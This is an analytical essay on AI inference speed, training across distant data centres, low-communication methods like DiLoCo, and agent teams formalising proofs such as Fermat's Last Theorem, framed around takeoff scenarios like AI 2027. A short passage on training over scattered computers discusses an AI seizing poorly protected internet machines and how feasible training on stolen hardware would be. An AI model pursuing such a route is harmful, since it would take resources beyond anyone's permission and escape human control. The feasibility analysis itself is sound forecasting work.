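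Conventional designs are getting faster too. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that the Ultrafast mode runs on Nvidia's standard Blackwell chips at up to eight times the model's normal speed, partly because OpenAI used its own models to improve the software. In Xie and colleagues' benchmark, Nvidia's GB300 racks produced 20 times as many tokens as H100s at 40 tokens a second per user and 100 times as many at 120, so the newer hardware also loses proportionally less throughput when each user is served faster.

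OpenAI also has its own inference chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, found that the chip beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test on several leading open models. The leading company in AI 2027 gets a chip of this kind in 2027, slightly later than OpenAI did.

### The fastest speeds of 2026

The table lists the fastest published speeds for models of different sizes. The last column uses AI 2027's estimate of human speed, 13.3 tokens a second. This is the highest of the common estimates, so it gives the models the smallest speed advantage over humans.

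| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Tokens per second | Who measured | Times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | Taalas | 1,270 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis | 260 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Cerebras | 981 | Artificial Analysis | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | Undisclosed | Cerebras | Up to 750 | OpenAI | 56 |
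| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 70 | OpenRouter | 5 |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Tom's Hardware points out that Artificial Analysis tested Gemma on a private system that handled one request at a time. The next-fastest service, at 870 tokens a second, was serving the public. Nvidia showed 10,996 tokens a second on stage for the same model but called the figure self-reported. The Kimi result is the strongest evidence of how fast a large model can run. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Cerebras was running Kimi for business customers, 6.7 times faster than the next-best cloud service and 23 times faster than the median.

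GPT-5.6 Sol's speed matters most for the takeoff scenarios because the model was OpenAI's most capable at the time. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that the model runs at up to 14 times the standard speed. Cerebras says the model is identical to the ordinary version, with no shrinking or rounding of its weights, and Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) groups it with models of several trillion parameters.

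In AI 2027, Agent-4 thinks at 667 tokens a second in September 2027, a speed OpenAI reached a year earlier with Ultrafast. OpenAI didn't match the scenario's scale, since it first offered Ultrafast only to a select group of customers and tied wider access to having more capacity. Agent-5 thinks at 200 times human speed, or about 2,700 tokens a second, and that may not be far off either. Cerebras is aiming for up to 5,000 tokens a second on the largest models with a system due in 2027. That is a manufacturer's target, but Cerebras already has a product that runs at 750.

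Tasks speed up by less than token generation does. According to Cerebras's own figures, the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol finished a set of professional tasks 5.6 times faster than the standard one, and hard exam questions 6.9 times faster. If it generated tokens 14 times faster throughout, then about 12% of the original time on the professional tasks was spent on other things, such as running programs and waiting for tools, so even an infinitely fast model would finish those tasks only about nine times faster unless the tools sped up as well.

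### Getting more out of each step

Several methods produce more tokens, or more thought, from the same hardware. The best established is *speculative decoding*. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it does when reading a prompt, and keeps those before the first mistake. The output is the same as if the large model had run alone. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) puts the usual gain at about a factor of two.

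The gain is limited by how often the small model guesses right. If each guess has a probability a of being right, one pass of the large model yields at most 1/(1 − a) tokens on average, however many tokens the small model guesses. At 80% accuracy, that is at most five tokens per pass. Even if guessing takes no time, a tenfold gain requires 90% accuracy and a hundredfold gain requires 99%. A small model may be that accurate on routine code. To be that accurate on hard research, it would have to agree with the large model almost everywhere, which would leave little reason to run the large model.

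*Text diffusion models* generate many tokens at once. They start with a block of noise or blanks and improve the whole block over a number of passes. If 200 tokens take 20 passes, the model makes a tenth as many passes as an ordinary model, which needs one per token, though each pass involves more arithmetic. In May 2025 Google reported nearly 1,500 tokens a second for an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, that roughly matched a small conventional model at coding but did clearly worse on difficult science questions. The method works best when the parts of a text don't depend much on one another. In a long proof, the last line depends on all the earlier ones, and a model that generates them together may need so many passes that it loses its speed advantage.

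*Distillation* transfers a large model's skills to a smaller, faster one. By the square-root rule, a model has to be 100 times smaller to run ten times faster. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model was about 100 times smaller than its teacher, R1, and clearly worse at competition mathematics. The fivefold shrinkage Dean forecasts for the leading model in 2027 would make it about 2.2 times faster. Small models keep improving, and Epoch AI expects them to match today's best models quickly. Distillation can therefore make a given level of ability run faster over time, but the most capable model at any moment will usually be one of the slower ones.

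*Sparse models*, also called mixtures of experts, contain many blocks of weights (the experts) and use only a few of them for each token. *token economics* cites a comparison in which a sparse model using 370 million parameters per token did about as well as an ordinary model with 1.3 billion. The sparse model needed 3.5 times less arithmetic per token, but it had 64 experts and many more parameters to store.

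Sparsity speeds up a model more when it handles fewer requests at once. If each token uses one expert in 32, then by Erdil's formula, serving a single request means reading 3% of the expert weights at each step. Serving ten together means reading 27%, and serving a hundred means reading 96%, because different requests need different experts. A copy with the hardware to itself therefore gets nearly the whole saving. But a sparse model still has to go through all its layers, so sparsity doesn't shorten the exchanges between chips. Kimi K2.6 is already sparse, so its speed in the table includes this gain.

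The remaining method is AI 2027's "neuralese", or reasoning in vectors instead of words. Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta tested a version on a small language model in 2024. On one set of logic puzzles, the model needed about nine steps instead of 90 and did slightly better. On school mathematics, it needed a third as many steps but solved only 34% of the problems, compared with 43% when it reasoned in words. A tenfold gain is therefore possible on simple puzzles, but both tasks are far simpler than research.

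### Another factor of ten, or of a hundred

Ten times the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol would be 7,500 tokens a second. At that speed, a model with 250 layers, like Dean's, would have about half a microsecond per layer. A single hop between Groq chips takes most of that time, so chips could no longer share the work of a layer, and each layer would have to fit on one chip or wafer. Cerebras already builds its systems this way, and its 2027 target of 5,000 tokens a second is two thirds of the required speed. A modest gain from a smaller model or better guessing could make up the difference, so another factor of ten over 2026 speeds looks achievable within a few years.

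Chips with built-in weights are another way to get the same factor. Taalas's chip ran its 8-billion-parameter model about 8.5 times faster than Cerebras did, according to Nexithon Technologies. At 8 billion parameters per chip, a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 chips and a long chain of hand-offs between them. A laboratory would also have to manufacture new chips for every new model. That might suit a product that stays the same for a year, but it would work very badly in a takeoff, because models would go out of date before the factory finished making their chips.

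A 100-fold speedup would mean 75,000 tokens a second, or about 0.05 microseconds per layer. One hop between chips takes nearly seven times as long, so improving the network would not be enough for a large, deep model that produces one token per pass. The model would have to become much smaller and shallower, or produce dozens of tokens in each pass without losing quality. Text diffusion is the most direct way to attempt the latter, but nobody has yet shown it working at that scale on the hardest problems. Vector reasoning could in principle add another large speedup, but it would do so by reducing the number of steps per problem, which tokens per second does not measure.

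## Running one system across several data centres

A project that absorbed its rivals would take over machines in many places, including OpenAI's site in Texas, xAI's in Tennessee and Microsoft's in Wisconsin and Georgia. How well those machines could work together depends on the bandwidth of the links between them, which is the amount of data they carry per second, and on their latency, which is the delay before a message arrives. Laying more fibre adds bandwidth, but latency can't fall below the time light takes to cover the distance.

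Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives link speeds for Fairwater, the company's family of very large AI data centres. Each rack holds up to 72 Nvidia chips, and each chip exchanges data with others in its rack at 1.8 terabytes (14.4 terabits) a second. Between racks, each chip gets 0.8 terabits a second, an eighteenth as much. Cables within the building also add delay. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometre of glass fibre, so 200 metres of cable adds a microsecond, about as long as a whole message between neighbouring chips takes. Microsoft built its Atlanta site on two storeys partly to keep the cables short.

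Links between sites carry a great deal of data in total but little per chip. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) describes an 83-kilometre link, built by the data-centre company WhiteFiber and two partners, that carries 136 terabits a second. If 100,000 chips shared it, each would get about a ten-thousandth of the bandwidth it has inside a rack. A signal makes the round trip in 0.9 milliseconds, of which light needs 0.83 to cover the distance, so better equipment could hardly shorten the trip.

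Two longer links complete the table. Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. The ring of 23 sites is a hypothetical design from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

| Link | Distance | Bandwidth | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
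| Chips in one rack | Metres | 14.4 terabits a second per chip | Under 1 microsecond per hop |
| Racks on one site | Hundreds of metres | 0.8 terabits a second per chip | A few microseconds |
| WhiteFiber's two sites | 83 km | 136 terabits a second in total | 450 microseconds |
| Microsoft's two Fairwater sites | 1,100 km | Undisclosed | At least 5,600 microseconds |
| Epoch AI's ring of sites | 4,800 km | 6,000 terabits a second per link | 24,000 microseconds |

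### One thought or one update over 1,000 kilometres

Light in fibre takes 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres. Suppose engineers divided every layer of Dean's 250-layer model between two sites that far apart, with two exchanges per layer:

500 exchanges × 5 milliseconds = 2.5 seconds per token

That is 0.4 tokens a second, or 3% of human speed by AI 2027's measure. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode is nearly 1,900 times faster. Adding more fibre wouldn't help, because almost all of the delay is travel time. Even in a vacuum, light would take 3.3 milliseconds per crossing, so the model would still need 1.7 seconds per token.

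The model could instead be split just once, with the first 125 layers in one city and the rest in the other. Each token then crosses once, and the result has to come back before the next token can start. The round trip takes 10 milliseconds, which allows at most 100 tokens a second. That speed is usable, but the split gains the owner nothing, because Dean's whole model fits in one rack. Much larger models would fit on one site too. Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that Fairwater can support training models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. At half a byte each, 200 trillion parameters take up 100 terabytes, or about seven racks.

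Training across two sites is a different problem, because each site can hold its own copy of the model and exchange only the updates. A full update of a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter is 16 terabits, which takes 16 seconds to send over a one-terabit-per-second link. More fibre does help here, since the same update would take 0.12 seconds on WhiteFiber's link.

Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated a 1,000-kilometre fibre link carrying such updates. One wavelength, or colour of light, carried 52 billion values a second at 16 bits each, so a trillion values would take 19 seconds. Rounding each value to five bits cut that to about six seconds. Epoch AI's design puts 64 wavelengths on each pair of fibres, which would further cut the time to a tenth of a second. The five-bit figure needs some caution because Reddy established it on a toy network of 22,000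 parameters. A language model with 70 million parameters managed with one bit per value, but only early in its training.

### The latency wall

Training is also a long sequence of steps, because the chips have to correct the model's parameters after each batch of text before starting the next. Spreading a batch over more chips speeds up each step, and a larger batch can use more chips. But beyond the *critical batch size*, the correction is already so precise that extra text in the batch improves it little.

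Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, asked how large a training run could get in three months if money and chips were no obstacle. They assumed a model of 100 layers, each needing two large multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. They allowed 9 microseconds of unavoidable delay for each multiplication, half of it inside the chip and half on the network:

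4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds per training step

A three-month run then has time for about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model can train on 8.6 × 10^15 tokens. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that much text suits a model with 430 trillion parameters, which takes about 2 × 10^31 operations to train. Adding more chips would not let a larger run finish in time, a limit that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the "latency wall".

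Chips start to lose efficiency well before that. At around 2 × 10^28 operations, a thousandth of the wall, the efficiency of H100s falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. Limited bandwidth causes this decline, so faster links between servers can postpone it. With enough bandwidth, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected good efficiency up to about 3 × 10^30 operations, when latency becomes the limit.

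The wall moves a long way when the assumptions change, because its height depends on a square:

largest run ∝ (batch size × training time ÷ (layers × delay))²

Halving the delay makes the largest possible run four times as big. If every one of those exchanges had to cross 1,000 kilometres, the delay would rise from 9 microseconds to 5 milliseconds, and by the same formula the largest possible run would be about 7 × 10^25 operations. That is a seventh of what Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025. A merged project that divided layers between cities that far apart couldn't repeat the Grok 4 run in three months, whatever hardware it had.

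Batch size was the weakest assumption. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million tokens, 16 times the assumed figure. Changing only the batch size raises the wall about 250-fold, to 5 × 10^33 operations. Epoch AI extrapolates to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a very large run, based on newer research in which that size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training text. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had allowed for something like this in their most optimistic case, which puts the wall at 3 × 10^36 operations. A run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

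A project would run out of power long before it reached any of these limits. By Epoch AI's figures, a run of 5 × 10^28 operations needs 10 gigawatts for about 100 days, so even a run at the original wall would need 400 times as much energy on the same hardware. For the training runs of the next few years, the wall is mainly a reason to keep each layer's work in one place.

### Training across cities with dedicated fibre

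Developers reduce the delay by giving each site a full copy of the model and a share of every batch. The sites work separately and average their corrections at the end of each step, a method called *data parallelism*. This requires one round trip between sites per step instead of several per layer.

Epoch AI used this method to plan a training run across its 23 hypothetical sites, each next to an American gas power plant with spare capacity. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each step takes about 5 seconds with batches of 1.1 billion tokens. One set of corrections is about 1,150 terabits, which takes 0.19 seconds to send over a link of 6,000 terabits a second. The 4,800 kilometres of fibre add 0.024 seconds. If the sites paused during every exchange, a 100-day run would last about five days longer. The network would cost roughly $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the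 data centres.

The result depends on the very large batches, which are extrapolated. With DeepSeek's batch of 63 million tokens, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds would make the run about 80% longer unless the sites could compute and communicate at the same time. More fibre would remove most of that delay, but the travel time would still add about 9%.

Companies have begun to build such networks. Microsoft's Atlanta site started operating in October 2025 with a direct connection to the one in Wisconsin, and the company has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre to link its AI sites. It intends to run single training jobs across them. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said in the company's announcement that the largest jobs now need more than one data centre. Microsoft chose distant locations because it could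 get land and power there. The announcement gives no figure for the efficiency lost over the distance.

Google had already trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, though it is unclear how far apart they were. It later split Gemini 2.5's training among nearby buildings. In May 2025 Nvidia tested a similar approach with a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

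A newly merged project might not have these connections. Its sites would have belonged to competitors that had no reason to link them, and Epoch AI expects permits for fibre across state lines to be complicated. Until the fibre was in place, the project would have to train with much less communication between sites.

### Synchronising rarely

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method for training one model across several sites. Each site starts with the same model and trains it on different text for up to 500 steps without contacting the others. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The sites average these differences, and a second optimiser uses the average to update the shared model, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site then starts again from the updated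 model. Exchanging updates every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the data traffic by a factor of 500.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into groups and sends each group at a different time, while training continues. It also rounds each value to four bits before sending it. Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model would then send 40 terabits per round. If a round lasted 500 five-second steps, this would need a link of 16 gigabits a second, about a fiftieth of the capacity of one wavelength.

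Sites still had to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Each site trains at its own pace and sends parts of its model to a central program, which waits briefly and then combines whatever has arrived. The program gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that breaks down misses some rounds and picks up the current version of the model when it returns.

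This matters because chips in large clusters fail constantly. If 1.2 million chips each fail once a year, one fails every 26 seconds on average. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulation of such a cluster in which eight independent groups of chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that can drop failed chips and continue. It also reports a real run that trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions. The connections between regions carried only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, yet training ran more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have over the same links.

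Two other experiments come close to what a merger would require. In the first, Douillard, Rush and colleagues combined two generations of Google's chips, one up to 18% slower than the other. The resulting model scored about as well as one trained with all sites waiting for each other. In the second, they quadrupled the number of chips partway through, for half of the run's total computation. This cut training time by 38%, almost the most the extra chips could have saved, compared with 20% for conventional training. Both experiments used 2-billion-parameter models and only Google's hardware, so they don't show that a project could add a rival's Nvidia chips to a frontier run just as smoothly.

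#### The cost in efficiency

Estimates differ on how much training efficiency is lost when data centres synchronise only rarely. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) draws on earlier tests of DiLoCo, in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If a merger gave a project 2.5 times as many chips, but it had to spread its training over eight sites in this way, its effective training compute would grow by a factor of about 1.7.

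The 2026 results look better. Models trained with the decoupled method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models. The two methods also produced about equal scores at every model size up to 9 billion parameters. However, benchmark averages are a coarse measure and may not reveal a modest loss of compute. Nobody has published a comparison at the size of the leading models. A project with enough fibre doesn't need the decoupled method, because it can synchronise at every step, as in Epoch AI's design.

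#### Training on scattered computers

In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, an AI gains power by taking over badly protected machines on the internet. Training across such machines is far harder than training across a few large data centres. A home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek's V3 at that rate with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years.

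Methods like DiLoCo make small versions of this possible. The start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on computers that worked separately for 38 minutes and then synchronised for seven. By the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest centralised ones. Compute for internet training had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in a little over five years.

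Epoch AI doubts that decentralised training over the internet will catch up with centralised training this decade, mostly because the organisers would struggle to collect enough machines. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. At that rate, 100 days would give 2 × 10^25 operations, about the scale of GPT-4. An AI that stole computers wouldn't need volunteers, but it would still have slow connections, and training becomes less efficient as sites are added. Extending the trend from one to eight sites suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute for the same result.

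### What spreads and what stays in one place

Separate copies of a model are the easiest thing to distribute, because each runs on its own rack and sends out only text. At 17 bits per token, the 200 million tokens a second from Agent-4's 300,000 copies come to 3.4 gigabits a second. A single wavelength of light in a fibre could carry more than 200 times as much. Even if the copies exchanged "neuralese", with 1,000 times as much information per step, the traffic would fit on one pair of fibres. Sending every site a new version of Dean's 5-terabyte model would take 40 seconds on a one-terabit link.

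Some forms of training consist largely of this kind of work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and software adjusts the model's parameters to favour the attempts that scored best. Separate copies of the model can make the attempts, even if they are two to five updates out of date. Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model on attempts from more than 800 machines, which together used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the parameters. The larger the share of such work in AI development, the less a merged project would lose by having its chips in different cities.

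A single fast line of thought gains nothing from distant chips, because any larger computer has longer delays between its parts. Very fast systems therefore have to be small. Sandberg (1999) studied this problem in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, which considers hypothetical computers the size of planets, often called "Jupiter brains". Bostrom later made a similar point when he expected fast minds to gather in one building.

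Sandberg calculated that a solid ball of diamond could have a radius of about 9,760 kilometres before its own gravity crushed it. A ball of half the density could have twice the radius and four times the mass to compute with, but light would take 130 milliseconds to cross it instead of 65.

Sandberg's later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* compares the signal delay with the time one local processing step takes. Signals take up to 100 milliseconds to travel between parts of the human brain, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the longest delays last around ten firing cycles.

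For a language model producing 750 tokens a second, the 5-millisecond delay to a site 1,000 kilometres away is about the time it takes to produce four tokens. Relative to their speed, copies in different cities could therefore exchange finished text with less delay than distant parts of a brain exchange signals. But if the model has 250 layers, each layer takes only about 5 microseconds, and the delay is over 900 times as long. Sandberg suggested that large systems could cope with delays by dividing into compact modules. For a merged AI project, the natural module is one copy of the model on one rack.

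## Many copies on one problem: agent teams in 2025 and 2026

The chips gained from a merger would mostly run extra copies of a model. Whether those copies can do the work of a single faster mind depends on how well the work can be split among them.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, described the basic limit in 1967. Suppose a fraction s of a job has to happen in a fixed order, while N workers can share the rest perfectly. Together they finish the job faster than one worker by a factor of

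1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

As N grows, this approaches 1/s. If 5% of a job has to happen in order, no number of copies can finish it more than 20 times faster than one copy could. The table shows how much 2.5 times as many copies, the gain from AI 2027's merger, would speed up such a job.

| Copies before the merger | Speed-up before | Speed-up after | Gain from the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.3 times | 14.5 times | 41% |
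| 1,000 | 19.6 times | 19.8 times | 1% |
| 300,000 | 20 times | 20 times | 0.004% |

Running every copy twice as fast would halve the time in every row, because it speeds up the ordered part too.

John Gustafson, another computer scientist, objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs instead of finishing the same one sooner. Similarly, a project with 300,000 copies could work on thousands of problems at once, so Amdahl's limit restricts how soon any one result arrives but not how many arrive.

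Growth economists use a softer rule for research as a whole. In models that follow Charles Jones's work from the 1990s, the pace of discovery rises with the number of researchers raised to a power, λ (lambda):

pace of research ∝ (number of researchers)^λ

A λ below 1 means that researchers duplicate one another's work, which is called the "stepping on toes" effect. Economists find λ hard to measure because the number of researchers has risen while new ideas have become harder to find. Modellers mostly assume a value, often between 0.5 and 1. In that range, 2.5 times as many researchers make progress 1.6 to 2.5 times faster. Aschenbrenner's estimate that a million times the research effort brings ten times the pace corresponds to an exponent of only about 0.17. But he meant it to be conservative, and it also allows for a shortage of chips for experiments.

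The exponent λ also determines when speed is worth more than copies. By Steinhardt's rule, k³ copies can be traded for one copy that runs k² times faster, so speed is better if λ is below two thirds. The threshold is slightly lower at market prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price per token, or five times the price per hour, which is better than more copies if λ is below about 0.57. Both thresholds fall within the range that economists assume for λ, so the choice depends on the task.

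### Three very large proofs

Agent teams have had their clearest successes in formal mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Formalising a theorem means rewriting its human proof in such a language, including the steps that mathematicians skip as obvious.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long. Dozens of copies of Claude wrote the formal version in 11 days, producing about 6 billion tokens and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave occasional instructions about priorities. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics during the run, and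 the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026) by DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory whose software solved the problem. This is the stepping-on-toes effect on a small scale. Prove2Me keeps a shared map of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can look up what still needs a proof.

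Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run with 1,000 agents and a newer model. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, which used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. The team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than the first team.

Less than half of that gain came from extra copies. The second team needed only a third as many tokens, and its proof was a seventh as long. It also started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (minor theorems) from the first run. Total output only tripled, from about 6,300 tokens a second to 19,400, although there were at least ten times as many agents. The 1,000 agents averaged only 19 tokens a second each, so they probably spent much of their time waiting for proofs to compile or for useful work.

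The largest project so far formalized the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of the proof, 43.1 million lines long.

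People played a larger part in this project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and shows the blueprint that the agents received at the start. The blueprint divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). The agents also found a false claim in a 1986 argument on which the classification relied. Repairing it required a new theorem, which Axiom worked on with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the original classification project.

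Teams of agents writing software have produced more mixed results. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a program that translates C into machine code. It could build the core of the Linux operating system, and the project cost $20,000. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how thousands of agents wrote most of a web browser in a week. The browser had flaws, which Cursor, the company behind the project, had expected.

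| Project | Agents | Time | Result | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first run | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million lines | Occasional instructions on priorities |
| Fermat, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | A seventh as long | Supplied statements and lemmas, then gave no direction |
| Finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million lines | Directed the agents and helped to repair a gap |
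| C compiler | 16 | Nearly 2,000 sessions | 100,000 lines | Set the task |
| Web browser | Thousands | 1 week | Working but imperfect | Built the system that ran the agents |

### Why proofs divide so well

Unlike most work, a formal proof is made of pieces that each have an exact specification (the statement to prove) and that a computer can check without anyone reading them. An agent can therefore rely on another agent's theorem without knowing how it was proved.

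Agents can also use a theorem before anyone has proved it. If theorem C depends on B and B depends on A, three agents can work on them at the same time, as long as they have agreed on the exact statements. This is one reason Prove2Me keeps each statement in a separate file from its proof. Much of the work on a long chain of theorems can therefore be done in parallel, even though it appears sequential.

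Writing the right statements becomes the hard part, because a false one wastes the work of every agent that relies on it. In the first Fermat run, other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's planned argument, and the second agent abandoned that argument.

These teams also worked from proofs that mathematicians had already found. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, sees the result as evidence of how far formalisation has come, but says we learn nothing about mathematics itself from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

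Finding the proof was much harder to divide. After a reviewer found a gap in his first version in 1993, Wiles spent a year repairing it, at first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. The solution was an approach he had discarded earlier. A thousand copies of Wiles would probably have returned to it sooner, but hardly in nine hours, the time it would take if the year's work could be divided perfectly among them. AI systems have since found important new proofs, so they can do this kind of work too, but the formalisation projects don't show how much faster a large team would do it than a single copy.

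### One agent against several

Reports of successful agent teams rarely include a comparison with a single agent given the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave single agents and small teams the same tools, instructions and computing budget on six sets of tasks. In some teams the agents worked separately, in some they reported to a coordinator, in some they debated as equals, and in some they did both of the last two. The table's last column gives the range of average results across these four kinds of team, relative to a single agent.

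| Task | One agent's success rate | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Searching the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The average effect was almost exactly zero. Financial analysis gained because it divides naturally into separate tasks. One agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third studies its operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings.

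In the Minecraft tasks, each step changes what the next step has to work with. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. The team then spent much of its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was little left to gain and coordination still added overhead. Teams used between 1.6 and 6 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Having a coordinator check the work helped limit mistakes, which by one measure multiplied about 17-fold in teams of separate agents but only about fourfold in teams with a coordinator.

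This is the best evidence available on small teams, but the study tested something narrower than a merger. Kim and colleagues held the total budget fixed, so each team member got less computing than the lone agent, whereas a merged project would have more computing in total. They measured success rather than finishing time. Their teams had at most four agents and used 2025 models, and some of the software results rest on only 20 problems per setting. Their formula explains a little over a third of the variation in performance, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide.

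Newer work on software suggests that the best team size can be quite small. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested agents building web applications and found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, total token use grew faster than the team. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later because the number of possible conversations grows with the square of the team's size. Eight workers form 28 pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500. The second Fermat team avoided most of these conversations by using a lead agent and a shared database.

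How a team is organised can matter more than its size. Cursor had an old and a new version of its agent system rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, with the same models and the same time limit. The new version passed 80% of a hidden test set within four hours. The old one got out of control, and Cursor had to pause it before the second hour. Cursor was testing its own product, but the gap is large. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that customers often use teams where a single agent would do better, though Anthropic expects this to change as models improve.

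### Steps that have to wait for one another

Some of these losses come from bad organisation, which better software can fix. Computer scientists have also studied whether some problems are hard to divide no matter how well the solvers cooperate.

Adding up a million numbers is easy to divide among processors. With enough of them, a computer can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. Rule 110 is a simple game in which eight rules determine each new row of black and white cells from the row before. By contrast with addition, nobody knows a general method for finding the millionth row that is much quicker than working through the rows in order.

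Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to AI in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They call a problem of size n "parallel" if a circuit can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of log n, with a number of components that grows no faster than some power of n. Any other problem is "inherently serial". They hypothesise that simulating physical systems, making a series of decisions and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial in general, and that extra parallel computing alone therefore won't be enough for these tasks.

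Mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 belongs to a class of problems called P-complete. A fast parallel method for any of these would yield fast parallel methods for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. Most experts believe that no such method exists, but this is unproven, so Liu and colleagues have to assume it. Under that assumption, they prove that some specially constructed decision problems are inherently serial. Their claim about mathematics in general is a conjecture, which they support by comparing school problems with known P-complete ones.

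They also prove that a common kind of diffusion model can't solve inherently serial problems with fixed-size answers, even with unlimited passes. This strengthens the doubt about using text diffusion to speed up a long proof. The theorem doesn't cover models whose answers grow in complexity with the problem, so the limit may not apply to some text generators.

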